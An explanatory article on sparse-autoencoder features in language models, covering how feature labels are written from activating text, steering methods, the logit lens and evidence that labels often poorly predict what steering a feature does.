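# The mismatch between a feature's text label and its effect when steered

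## Features, labels and steering

Feature steering changes what a large language model writes by altering its internal activity as it runs, without changing the prompt or the trained weights. Researchers first split that activity into components called features, each of which tends to be active on one kind of text. They then give each feature a short label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code". Someone who wants the model to write about bridges can look for a feature with a matching label and increase its activity. The output sometimes fits the label, but the model may instead write about something else, change its behaviour on an unrelated topic, or stop making sense.

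Features and their labels come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its inner parts. Knowing how researchers find features and what evidence they use to name them helps explain why a label can mislead.

### From the residual stream to features

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from those before it. At each token position it keeps a vector, typically thousands of numbers long, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into one score for each token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each token is to come next.

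Many neurons are active on several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret neurons individually. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) gives the likely cause as superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of them. A space of a thousand dimensions has only a thousand exactly perpendicular directions but far more that are nearly perpendicular, so a model can represent many concepts with some interference between them.

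A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the packing. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write it as two equations, where x is the residual stream vector at one token:

a(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The top equation is the encoder. It multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset, and applies σ, a function that sets negative values to zero and, in some versions, small positive values too. The result, a, is much longer than x and contains one number for each feature, which is that feature's activity on this token. The bottom equation is the decoder, which computes x̂, an approximation of x. Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one feature, so x̂ is a fixed offset plus a sum of decoder directions, each multiplied by its feature's activity.

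Training penalizes both the difference between x̂ and x and the total activity in a. Without the penalty on activity, an SAE could reconstruct x accurately without separating the concepts in it. The penalty pushes the SAE to represent each token with a few features from a large dictionary. Training doesn't specify which concepts those features should represent.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this at the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. Their three SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. The reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, leaving up to 35% that no feature describes. In a comparison of 100 random features with 100 random neurons, a language model given a description of each predicted the features'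 activity on new text better than the neurons'.

### How a feature gets its label

An SAE gives each feature a direction and activation values, but no name. The standard way to name a feature starts with running the model and the SAE over a large body of text. Researchers record the feature's activity at every token and keep the passages where it is highest, called the top-activating examples. Templeton and colleagues drew theirs from two public collections of web and other text. They warn that features related to dialogue might not show up clearly, because neither collection contained the "Human/Assistant" dialogues on which Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude.

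Next, a person or a language model reads the examples and summarises what they have in common. With millions of features, it is nearly always a language model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took its labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the features of open models. Most of those labels came from gpt-3.5-turbo or gpt-4o-mini, two inexpensive OpenAI models.

To score the label, a language model then receives it with some new passages, but not the feature's real activity, and guesses how active the feature will be on each passage. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activities. Suppose the label is "references to the Golden Gate Bridge" and the guesses for four passages are 10, 8, 0 and 0. If the real activities are 9, 7, 1 and 0, the correlation is high and the label gets a good score. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge,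 Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) quotes this method from earlier work by Cunningham and colleagues, who call the correlation the feature's interpretability score.

Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, to grade how well a proposed description fitted the text on which a feature was active, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). It graded roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features. Strong activations scored well, but weak ones fitted the description less closely. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was also weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. This grading tests whether the concept is present when the feature is active. It was harder to measure how reliably the feature responds to the concept, and they made only a basic check, in which the bridge feature passed a test on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

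This procedure does not use the model's output. The examples are text that the model reads, the summary describes that text, and the score measures how well the summary predicts the feature's activity on similar text. Ronge and colleagues note that the labels therefore rest entirely on activations and are, a priori, independent of any influence on behaviour. A label could get a perfect score even if changing the feature had no effect. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could in principle respond consistently to something "and then have no function".

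They also have a small measurement that bears on this. On two prompts, they compared how active each feature was with how much the output changed when they removed it. The correlation was 0.12. An estimate based on gradients, which takes into account how sensitive the output is to each feature, reached about 0.81 against the same removals. Two prompts are not many, but on those two a feature's activity was a poor guide to its importance for the output. (Some researchers have since written labels from the output side instead.)

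### Four ways to steer

Steering changes a feature's activity while the model runs, and the remaining layers then compute from the changed activity. The main methods differ in how they treat the activity already present, which a toy case with two numbers in the residual stream can illustrate.

Let the feature's decoder direction be d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. At one token, the residual stream is (5, 5) and the SAE gives the feature an activity of a = 5. The feature contributes 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to the residual stream, and everything else contributes (2, 1). At another token, the feature is inactive (a = 0) and the residual stream is (2, 1).

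| Method | New vector | Where the feature is active, (5, 5) becomes | Where it is silent, (2, 1) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, strength 10 | x + 10d | (11, 13) | (8, 9) |
| Clamping at 10 | x + (10 − a)d | (8, 9) | (8, 9) |
| Scaling by 4 | x + (4 − 1)a·d | (14, 17) | (2, 1) |
| Removing | x − a·d | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

Steering by addition applies the same change to every token, on top of the feature's existing activity. Wu and colleagues steer this way and set the strength to a steering factor times the feature's maximum activity. Arad and colleagues also add, but they multiply the factor by the largest activity of any feature on the current prompt, so a factor of 10 does not mean the same strength in both papers. They also pass the changed activities through the decoder and continue the model's computation from the reconstruction, which discards the part of the vector that the SAE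 failed to capture.

Clamping fixes a feature's activity at one value, whatever the input. Templeton and colleagues split the residual stream into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, overwrite one feature's activity in the reconstruction, and add the error back unchanged. They do this at every token position, including those in the user's question. They set the value as a multiple of the feature's highest activity on their text, and they allow negative values, which the encoder itself never produces. When a feature is inactive, clamping and adding have the same effect, as the last column shows. That may be why the terms are not always kept distinct. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes its method as adding a constant, but refers readers for details to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which uses clamping. The choice can still affect results. On Google's Gemma 2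 models, Wu and colleagues found that steering by addition scored 0.165 on average and steering by clamping 0.088, both low on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

Scaling multiplies a feature's existing activation. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tried it on a safety-related feature after clamping had made the model safer but worse at other tasks. The aim was to do less damage by amplifying only an existing signal. Scaling has no effect when a feature's activation is zero, so it cannot bring a bridge into a conversation about soup unless the bridge feature is already slightly active.

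Removing a feature usually means setting its activity to zero. A more drastic version deletes everything along the feature's direction. In the toy case, the vector (5, 5) extends 7 units along d, but the SAE attributes only 5 of them to this feature. The other 2 come from the remainder (2, 1), which points partly the same way. Deleting all 7 leaves (0.8, −0.6) instead of the (2, 1) left by zeroing the feature. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives the clamping formula x + αv − uuᵀx for any steering vector v, whether or not it came from an SAE, where u is v rescaled to length 1. Setting α to zero gives the drastic version of removal. Anthropic lists such a method among those it had not tried, and notes that it would affect several correlated features at once.

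### The logit lens

There is a cheap way to guess what a feature pushes the model to write without running the model at all. The last step of a transformer multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector per vocabulary token, to get that token's score, or logit. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this last step early, to a vector from some layer inside the model. Arad and colleagues apply it to the decoder direction of feature i:

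ℓ(f_i) = W_unembedᵀ LN(W_dec^i)

LN is the normalisation the model applies before its final step. The output is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens (Arad and colleagues take the top 20) are those the feature directly promotes.

In the toy case, suppose the unembedding vectors are (1, 2) for "bridge" and (−1, 0.5) for "soup". The direction d = (0.6, 0.8) then has a dot product of 2.2 with the "bridge" vector and −0.2 with the "soup" vector. Ignoring normalisation and any effect of the change on later layers, adding 10d to the residual stream would raise the logit of "bridge" by 22 and lower that of "soup" by 2.

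Shu and colleagues explain that the logit lens makes sense for features in the middle of the model because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so vectors there stay comparable to the ones that the final step expects. In their example, the two kinds of evidence agree. The feature is strongly active on a passage about cooking and starch, and its top tokens include "food", "Foods" and "products". But the method has a significant limitation for a middle-layer feature, because half the network comes after it, and those layers can respond to the change in ways that the projection leaves out. The logit lens provides evidence about the output side that the standard labelling procedure never collects, but it covers only the direct path.

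### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The mismatch did not look like much of an obstacle in May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues reported steering effects that fit their features' labels. In their largest SAE, one feature's top examples were nearly all references to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they clamped it to ten times its maximum activity, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. They clamped another feature, labelled as transit infrastructure, to five times its maximum and asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. The answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

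Anthropic then put the steered model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would advise a user with $10 to spend it on the bridge toll, and when asked for a love story, it would write one about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer Willison (2024) reports asking the model for pet pelican names and getting "Golden Gate" as the first suggestion. Anthropic called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations.

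The demonstration was a fair test for the features it covered. The researchers wrote their interpretations from text on which the features were active, then intervened where the features were inactive, and the output still matched. Templeton and colleagues called this compelling evidence that their interpretations match how the model uses the features. But they had picked these features because they were easy to interpret, and they say the selection does not represent the rest. A label can also fit the output without predicting it in detail. The transit feature was active on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes, so a walk across a bridge fits its label, but the label gave no reason to expect a bridge rather than a train or a tunnel. In October, Anthropic tested 29 features on standard benchmarks and reported that the contexts in which a feature is active do not always predict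 its effects.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested separately what activated a code error feature and what steering it did, and the feature's label fit both sets of results. Templeton and colleagues first showed that the feature was active on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on a typo in English prose. They noted that this showed only that the feature responded to bugs, so they ran steering experiments to test whether it also controlled the model's behaviour. On correct code, clamping the feature to three times its maximum activation made the model invent an error message. On faulty code, clamping it to minus five times its maximum made the model predict the output that the code would have given without the bug.

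Ronge and colleagues make the same separation in their working definition, which they take from the philosopher Freiesleben. Part of a model represents a concept only if it is active when the concept appears in the input and manipulating it changes the concept's role in the model's prediction. A label can therefore describe what activates a feature or what the feature does. The standard procedure gathers evidence only about what activates the feature, but a person about to turn it up needs to know what it does.

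## Errors in the labels themselves

Some labels written from top-activating examples don't even describe what activates the feature. In January 2026, Ronge and colleagues published an audit of features in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They used a public set of 32 SAEs, one for each layer, each with about 32,000 features labeled by OpenAI's o4-mini. They compared the labels of selected features with the features' activity on short test passages, then steered with those features.

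Some labels fitted both the feature's activity and the steered text. The feature for "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness" was active on words such as "grief" and "sorrow". With the feature turned up, the model continued "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with "the day I lost my sight". The labels of a feature for "would have" constructions and a feature for lists were also accurate in both respects.

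### Too narrow, too broad, or about spelling

A label is too narrow if the feature is active on more than the label covers. One feature was labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", but it was also active on the exposure of a photograph. When Ronge and colleagues turned it down on a prompt about camera settings, the word "exposure" disappeared from the output and the phrase "way a picture looks" appeared instead. Someone who turned this feature down to reduce text about hazards would also change text about cameras.

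The opposite error is a label that is too broad. A feature labelled "words related to coffee" was active on only two items in a list of coffee terms, "frappuccino" and "arabica". The label "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was both too broad and too narrow, because its feature was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on whatever followed "cup of" or "drank", including poison.

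Other labels described a concept when the feature actually responded to spelling. A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" did not activate on the coffee terms in a passage about a barista, where "coffee" is a single token. It activated on the fragment "coff", which occurs in both "coffeeshop" and "coffin". Another feature, labeled as "Morocco" and related concepts, also activated on "morsel" and "morals". With this feature turned up, the model continued "My day starts" with "in the morning" and never mentioned Morocco. But on a prompt about a country in North Africa, turning up the same feature changed the answer from Algeria to Morocco, so the label would have seemed correct to anyone who tried only that prompt.

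Ronge and colleagues chose these cases by hand and give no failure rate. They also can't always tell whether the labelling model described a feature badly or the feature itself mixes several concepts.

### What the top examples leave out

The labelling model receives only a few passages, and which ones depends on the corpus. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how much the corpus can matter in BERT, an early language model from Google. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase.

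Bolukbasi and colleagues had people look for patterns in sets of ten top-activating sentences. Two people read each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of sets of random sentences. But the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four corpora. Readers also found patterns for 82% of random directions, though there was no reason to think the model used those directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues propose that each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's activation space and that similar sentences lie close together within it, so the far end of almost any direction contains a cluster of similar sentences. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction has one meaning.

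A mixed corpus helps prevent the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues this for The Pile, a collection of many kinds of text, but concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum in only one kind. SAE labels also depend on the corpus because they come from top examples, but Bolukbasi and colleagues' figure of 2.5 patterns doesn't apply to SAE features, which they didn't study.

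Top examples also leave out weak activity. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labeled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" that was active on 96.67% of tokens. Very little text is about climate change, so nearly all of this feature's activity must fall outside its label. They quote Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who warned in 2023 that some mixing of meanings "may be hiding in low activations".

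A few features are most active on the marker that opens every text, sometimes by orders of magnitude. One is labeled "monetary values and financial information". Steering with such features mostly had effects that matched their labels, though somewhat erratically. But many methods set the steering strength as a multiple of the feature's maximum activity, and if that maximum comes from the opening marker, the strength could be far too high for ordinary text.

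### Splitting and absorption

Even a careful reader of examples can mislabel a feature if SAE training has divided a concept awkwardly. When researchers train a larger SAE on the same model, one broad feature often splits into several narrower ones. Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE had one San Francisco feature, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple case in Google's Gemma 2 2B, where one feature was active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on those starting with a capital "L".

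Splitting does more harm when the labels fail to distinguish the narrower features, as happened in the Llama audit. Layer 18 had five features with coffee in their labels, such as "references to cafes and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label and measured all five features on all fifty terms. After rescaling to make the activations comparable, they found that the feature with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five sets, one of which was the café set. On the terms for coffee's cultural significance, the feature with that label scored 1.09, while the general feature "mentions of coffee and related terms" scored 4.16. A user who chose a feature for that topic by its label would have picked one that responded to it weakly.

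Absorption is harder to notice, because a feature seems to track a concept but does not activate on some instances of it. Chanin and colleagues describe a feature in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B that looks like a detector for tokens starting with S. It activates on most of them but not on "short". On that token, a feature for the word "short" activates instead and also carries the information about the first letter.

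The penalty on activity in SAE training explains why a "starts with S" feature can stay inactive on the token "short". Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. On this token, the model's activity contains s + w. An SAE with one feature for each direction would need an activity of 1 on both, for a total of 2. But the "short" feature could instead have the decoder direction (s + w)/√2, which also has length 1. It would then reproduce s + w exactly with an activity of √2, about 1.41, while the S feature stayed inactive. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is lower, so training favours this solution.

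Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss when one concept occurs only together with a more general one. They also produced absorption in a toy SAE with four features. The SAE recovered all four concepts when they were independent. When one concept occurred only alongside another, the feature for the more general concept did not activate whenever the specific one was present.

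Tests on Gemma confirmed that the "short" feature carries the information that the word starts with S. Its decoder direction is only about a fifth as well aligned with the S direction as the main S feature's, but it was about five times as active on "short", so it contributed a similar amount. Removing it hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other feature did. Once the S component was deleted from its direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

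Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. It can also occur outside spelling, at least in principle. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example that India implies Asia, so an "Asia" feature may not activate on India. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, also reports partial absorption, in which the general feature is still weakly active and other features make up the difference. Researchers still test new SAE designs for absorption, as in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

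Top-activating examples cannot reveal absorption, because they contain only passages on which the feature is active. The effect of absorption on steering depends on whether the feature is added or removed. In the toy SAE, the general feature kept the correct decoder direction but failed to activate on some of the inputs it should detect. If this holds in real models, adding the S feature should still push the model towards S, but removing it would do nothing on "short", where it is already inactive.

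### Testing a label by observation and by intervention

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues measured how often labels fail. They studied neurons, not SAE features. Researchers had already used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8, so these were among the best labels available.

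The prompt "The year after Y is" and a neuron labelled "years" illustrate the two tests. The observational test checks whether the neuron is active on years and on nothing else. A researcher runs the model on sentences that contain years to find cases where the neuron doesn't activate, then searches a large corpus for anything other than years that activates it.

In the intervention test, the researcher runs the model on "The year after 2000 is" and records the neuron's activity. The researcher then runs the model on "The year after 2023 is" with the neuron's activity set to the recorded value. If the model relies on this neuron for the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. If the answer doesn't change, the neuron may still respond to years, but its value does not determine the answer on this task.

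On the observational test, an average of 64% of the text that fitted a label activated the neuron, and only 50% of the text that activated the neuron fitted the label. Some errors followed a recognizable pattern. A neuron labelled "small or minor changes" was also strongly active on "drastic" and "major". A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and tended to be inactive on days that didn't follow "on".

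The usual score missed these errors because it used only ten passages for each neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron with the label "year 2000 and 2001" that is active only on "2000". The score can reflect the mistake only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages, and the chance of that is about 0.5% if one passage in a thousand contains it. Among the 300 neurons, the score correlated at −0.1 with accuracy on the observational test.

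The intervention test used tasks that GPT-2 XL could already do, such as converting miles to kilometres, changing a verb's tense or naming a country's capital. Neurons were ranked by how well their labels matched the concept and by the labels' scores, and then the activity of larger and larger groups was swapped. Neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as random neurons on most tasks, except those involving numbers, where they had more effect. Neurons chosen by how closely their activity followed the relevant tokens had a much larger effect on every task, so the model had influential neurons that selection by label missed.

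Some of this error comes from using single neurons as units, not from the labels. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, and superposition gives a reason to expect that. SAE features are supposed to be better units, so their labels may have lower error rates than neuron labels do.

### Steering failures in the Llama audit

Ronge and colleagues also found features whose labels looked sensible but poorly predicted the effect of steering. Without steering, the model continued "My favorite sport is" with baseball. With the feature labeled "mentions of tennis and related terms" steered at strength 1, it named soccer and then basketball, but not tennis. At strength 2, it wrote about tennis, then added several other sports.

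A feature with the label "references to the effects of coffee on health" was sensitive to smaller changes. At strength 5, the model's favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee. At 6 it became "a simple cup of hot tea", and coffee appeared only later in the text. At 8 the sentences became incoherent. A feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at each of strengths 2, 5 and 10.

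The audit shows one continuation of at most 70 tokens for each setting, sampled with some randomness. Even without steering, the drink prompt continues differently in different parts of the paper. The switch to soccer may therefore be chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for the robin, which appears at three strengths. The strengths are also hard to compare with those in other work, because the main text describes multiplying the feature's existing output, but the appendix describes multiplying the feature's vector.

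The comparison of three features with exactly the same label, "references to coffee", doesn't depend on a single odd output. Ronge and colleagues steered each of them on the prompt "My favorite drink is":

| Strength | Layer 6 feature | Layer 19 feature | Layer 29 feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Margarita, then coffee | Margarita | Margarita |
| 5 | Broken text about coffee | Fluent text about coffee | Margarita |
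| 10 | Broken | Fluent text about coffee | Fluent text about coffee |
| 30 | Broken | Broken | Fluent text about coffee |

At strength 5, steering with features that shared the same label could produce no visible effect, the intended effect or a ruined output. Some difference is expected because the features come from different layers, but the label contains no warning about it.

### Newer labels, and what they leave open

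Labelling has improved since GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and researchers can now use mixed corpora, stronger labelling models and tests for both kinds of error. But errors remain. The faulty labels in the Llama audit came from o4-mini, a fairly recent model, and *DECODE* (2026) still describes automated explainers as prone to unfaithful explanations. The scores may also need improvement. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, cites a paper titled "Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers".

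A newer approach describes features without using example passages. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserts a feature's decoder direction into a language model and trains the model's later layers to describe it. The trained system can describe features it has not seen before, including features from other SAEs and, with a small adapter, from other language models. This avoids the choice of top examples and starts from the vector that steering adds, whereas other methods write labels from the model's output. The resulting description is still a prediction about steering, and someone has to check it against steered text.

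Even with a perfect activation label, researchers would still need to find out what steering the feature does. The label would describe exactly when the encoder activates the feature, but steering adds the decoder direction, which is learned separately, and later layers then transform the result. For the absorbing feature in Gemma, "the word 'short'" could be a perfect activation label, yet turning the feature up would also push the model towards other words that start with S. Other features detect a concept but don't make the model write about it when steered.

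A label can also be wrong about what activates a feature but right about its effect when steered. The layer 29 "references to coffee" feature is active on "coff" and not on ordinary coffee terms, but when it was steered at strength 20, the model wrote, "I love the smell, taste, and feel of coffee".

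## Features that detect a concept but do not produce it

An activation label describes what the encoder detects, whereas steering acts through the decoder direction and the later layers. SAE training ties the encoder and decoder together to some extent, because the decoder has to reconstruct the vector that the encoder read. But the model uses the vector at the token "primary" mostly to predict the next token, and it bases that prediction partly on the current token being "primary". A feature that represents the current token can therefore be active on every "primary" in the corpus, be correctly labeled "primary", and still make the model write "school" when amplified.

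Arad and colleagues found a feature like this in Gemma 2 and proposed two scores to separate such features from more useful ones. They distinguish input features, which mainly respond to a pattern in the text the model reads, from output features, which, when amplified, make the model produce a recognisable kind of text.

### The input score and the output score

Both scores start from ℓ, the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature. For the input score, Arad and colleagues took 20 to 100 sentences from Neuronpedia on which the feature was strongly active. In each sentence they noted the token where its activity peaked. With T as the set of those peak tokens, the input score is:

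S_in = (number of tokens in T that are also in ℓ) / (number of tokens in T)

If 37 of 45 peak tokens are in ℓ, for example, the score is 0.822.

The output score requires an intervention. Arad and colleagues give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and steer the feature with a factor of 10. They then look at the model's prediction for the next token and find the token from ℓ that ranks highest in it. If r is that token's rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary, then:

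P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

S_out = P with steering − P without steering

Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the bracketed term stays close to 1 unless the token ranks very low. Even at rank 1,000, it is 0.996. Without steering, P is usually near zero, because few words on any given list are likely to follow "In my experience,". In practice, the output score is therefore roughly the probability of the most likely token in ℓ after strong steering.

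Two features show the difference. Arad and colleagues steered both on the prompt "She saw a":

| | Layer 8, feature 9508 | Layer 22, feature 8827 |
|---|---|---|
| Top logit lens tokens | Spellings of "primary" | Spellings of "hair" |
| Input score | 0.822 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.808 |
| Low strength | No visible effect | No visible effect |
| Medium strength | "a teacher who was responsible for teaching her son" | "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess, but her hair was hers" |
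| High strength | Repeats "school", with an occasional "primary" | Repeats "hair" |

With strong steering, the most likely "hair" token had a probability of about 81%, while the most likely "primary" token had about 0.0005%. Arad and colleagues count the "primary" feature's medium setting as having no effect, which may be too strict. The model wrote about a woman in black clothes at low strength and about a teacher at medium strength, so the feature may already have been moving the text towards schools, though one continuation isn't enough to tell. The feature does affect the output, but its effect is on what tends to follow the word "primary".

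The "hair" feature has the opposite problem. Its input score of 0 means that none of its peak tokens was on its list, so someone labelling it from those tokens alone would have had no reason to mention hair. A user searching the labels for "hair" could then miss the one feature that produces it.

When steering a feature makes a model react as if the concept were in its input, that reaction is sometimes what a person wants. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes a test in which researchers edited road images to add stop signs or pedestrians, or to turn a green light red. They recorded which SAE features responded to each edit and then increased those features directly. The features that responded most to the edits also tended to change the car's braking in the expected direction when increased. A driving model's output is a decision about how to respond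 to the road, so detecting a stop sign is closely tied to braking. A language model that detects the word "primary" can do many things other than write it again.

### From early layers to late ones

Arad and colleagues measured how common each kind is by sampling 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B (2,600 features) and Gemma 2 9B (4,200 features). In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. In the last third, input scores fell to near zero and output scores rose. Both scores were low in the layers between.

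When Arad and colleagues plotted features' input scores against their output scores, most features lay close to one axis or the other. The few that scored high on both had odd effects when steered. One feature in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B had an input score of 0.867 and an output score of 0.215, and "contact" was first in its list of 20 top tokens. Amplifying this feature made the model repeatedly write "lenses", a word further down the list. Another feature, with "missions" at the top of its list, produced "statement", and a third, with "long" at the top, produced "term".

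So these features got their output scores from words that often accompany the concept, as "school" accompanies "primary". Arad and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict, to check whether this pattern was general. Among features with an input score of at least 0.1, the words in the steered text tended to be ones that often occur with the feature's top token, whether the output score was high or low. They conclude that features with high input and output scores may be worse for steering than their output scores suggest.

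### Steering with and without a filter

A high output score after one prompt is useful only if it predicts what happens in longer text. Arad and colleagues steered each feature at twelve strengths on 50 neutral openings and had the model generate up to 20 tokens from each. They measured generation success, the average number of tokens from ℓ per text. To keep the text coherent, they discarded strengths that gave an average above three. They then picked the remaining strength with the best ratio of generation success to perplexity. Perplexity is a rough measure of fluency based on how surprising a text is to a language model, in this case Gemma 2 9B.

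Without filtering, generation success averaged about 0.5–0.6, or roughly one listed token for every two texts. Dropping features with an output score below 0.01 removed about 60% of them and raised the average by around 0.4. Raising the threshold to 0.9 brought the average to 1.1–1.4. Random subsets of the same sizes did no better than the full set.

Some of this gain comes from using later layers. Features from roughly the last 40% of each model's layers already averaged about 0.8 before filtering. Filtering raised their average to the same 1.1–1.4, so the filter helps even among later-layer features.

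The test is also partly circular. The output score measures the probability of tokens in ℓ, and generation success counts tokens in ℓ. A feature that gives those tokens almost no probability when steered strongly is bound to produce few of them in a longer text. The prompt used for the score, "In my experience,", is also one of the 50 openings. The result still has some value, because a score based on one predicted token carried over to other prompts, to longer text and to strengths that kept the text fluent. Filtering also improved results on AxBench, where a language model judges the text instead of counting tokens from ℓ. But low generation success doesn't show that a feature has no effect, because it may have an effect that the tokens in ℓ don't cover.

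### What a list of twenty tokens can miss

The input score also depends on the list. A feature could be active on every instance of "primary" and on nothing else, yet get an input score of 0 if its decoder direction promoted other tokens. The low scores in the middle layers are therefore ambiguous. Arad and colleagues suggest that features there play intermediate roles, but the logit lens may also be a poor guide to them. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and steering it had a strong effect.

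There is good evidence that logit lens accuracy correlates with steering effects. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested this on 24 pairs of contrasting concepts, such as Europe and Asia or metal and wood, in five models, without using an SAE. To steer towards an answer, Billa took the average residual stream on prompts with that answer, subtracted the average on prompts with other answers, and added the difference at some layer. To predict the effect, Billa applied the logit lens to the model's residual stream at every layer and measured how often the top token was the correct answer. Across concepts, the best accuracy at any layer correlated with the largest steering effect at 0.86–0.91.

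Billa also compared detecting an answer with producing it. On five sets of questions, including arithmetic and capital cities, a classifier trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B could separate prompts by their answer with over 93% accuracy at every layer. But steering in the early layers had no effect. In another test, Billa steered prompts about London towards Paris. Steering at layer 22 of 26 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at layer 13 didn't change the text.

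These results favour the logit lens somewhat, because every correct answer was a single token. The high correlations are also partly due to concepts that scored near zero on both measures. When Billa kept only concepts with a lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to 0.52 in Gemma 2 2B, although it stayed above 0.8 in the larger models. Odd and even numbers were a clear exception, with a moderate lens accuracy of 0.27 but almost no effect from steering, because the direction that separated the prompts did not point towards the token "odd", which ranked below 13,000th. The failure at layer 13 may also depend on steering strength, since Billa added the difference at its natural size, whereas Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature to ten times its maximum.

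A comparison on middle layers suggests that choosing features by their list of tokens misses some that steer well. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on a middle layer from each of three models, two from the Gemma 2 family and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B. They selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its likeliest next tokens, whichever tokens those were. On Gemma 2 2B, the selected features averaged 0.328 on AxBench's steering scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.233 for features chosen by output score and 0.133 with no selection. The order was the same on the other two models. All these scores are low, and Wang and colleagues kept the best-performing group of features for each SAE, which may make their method look better than it is.

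Two rankings of the SAEs, one by how well labels predicted their features' activity and one by how well the features steered, had a rank correlation of 0.30. The rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs of SAEs, where chance would give 50%. This compares whole SAEs rather than individual features, but it fits the other evidence that accurate activation labels are only a weak sign of good steering.

Twenty tokens can capture a topic's vocabulary, but they are likely to miss a change in style, which may spread over many ordinary words. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered a feature of Gemma 2 2B whose top examples contained disclaimers about being an AI. At one setting, the model stopped giving the disclaimer and wrote as a collective "we". A feature can also matter because later layers use it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts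 and Functions* (2026) calls some features "pointer-like" because they support the same function in different contexts without carrying the same information. No fixed list of tokens would describe these features well.

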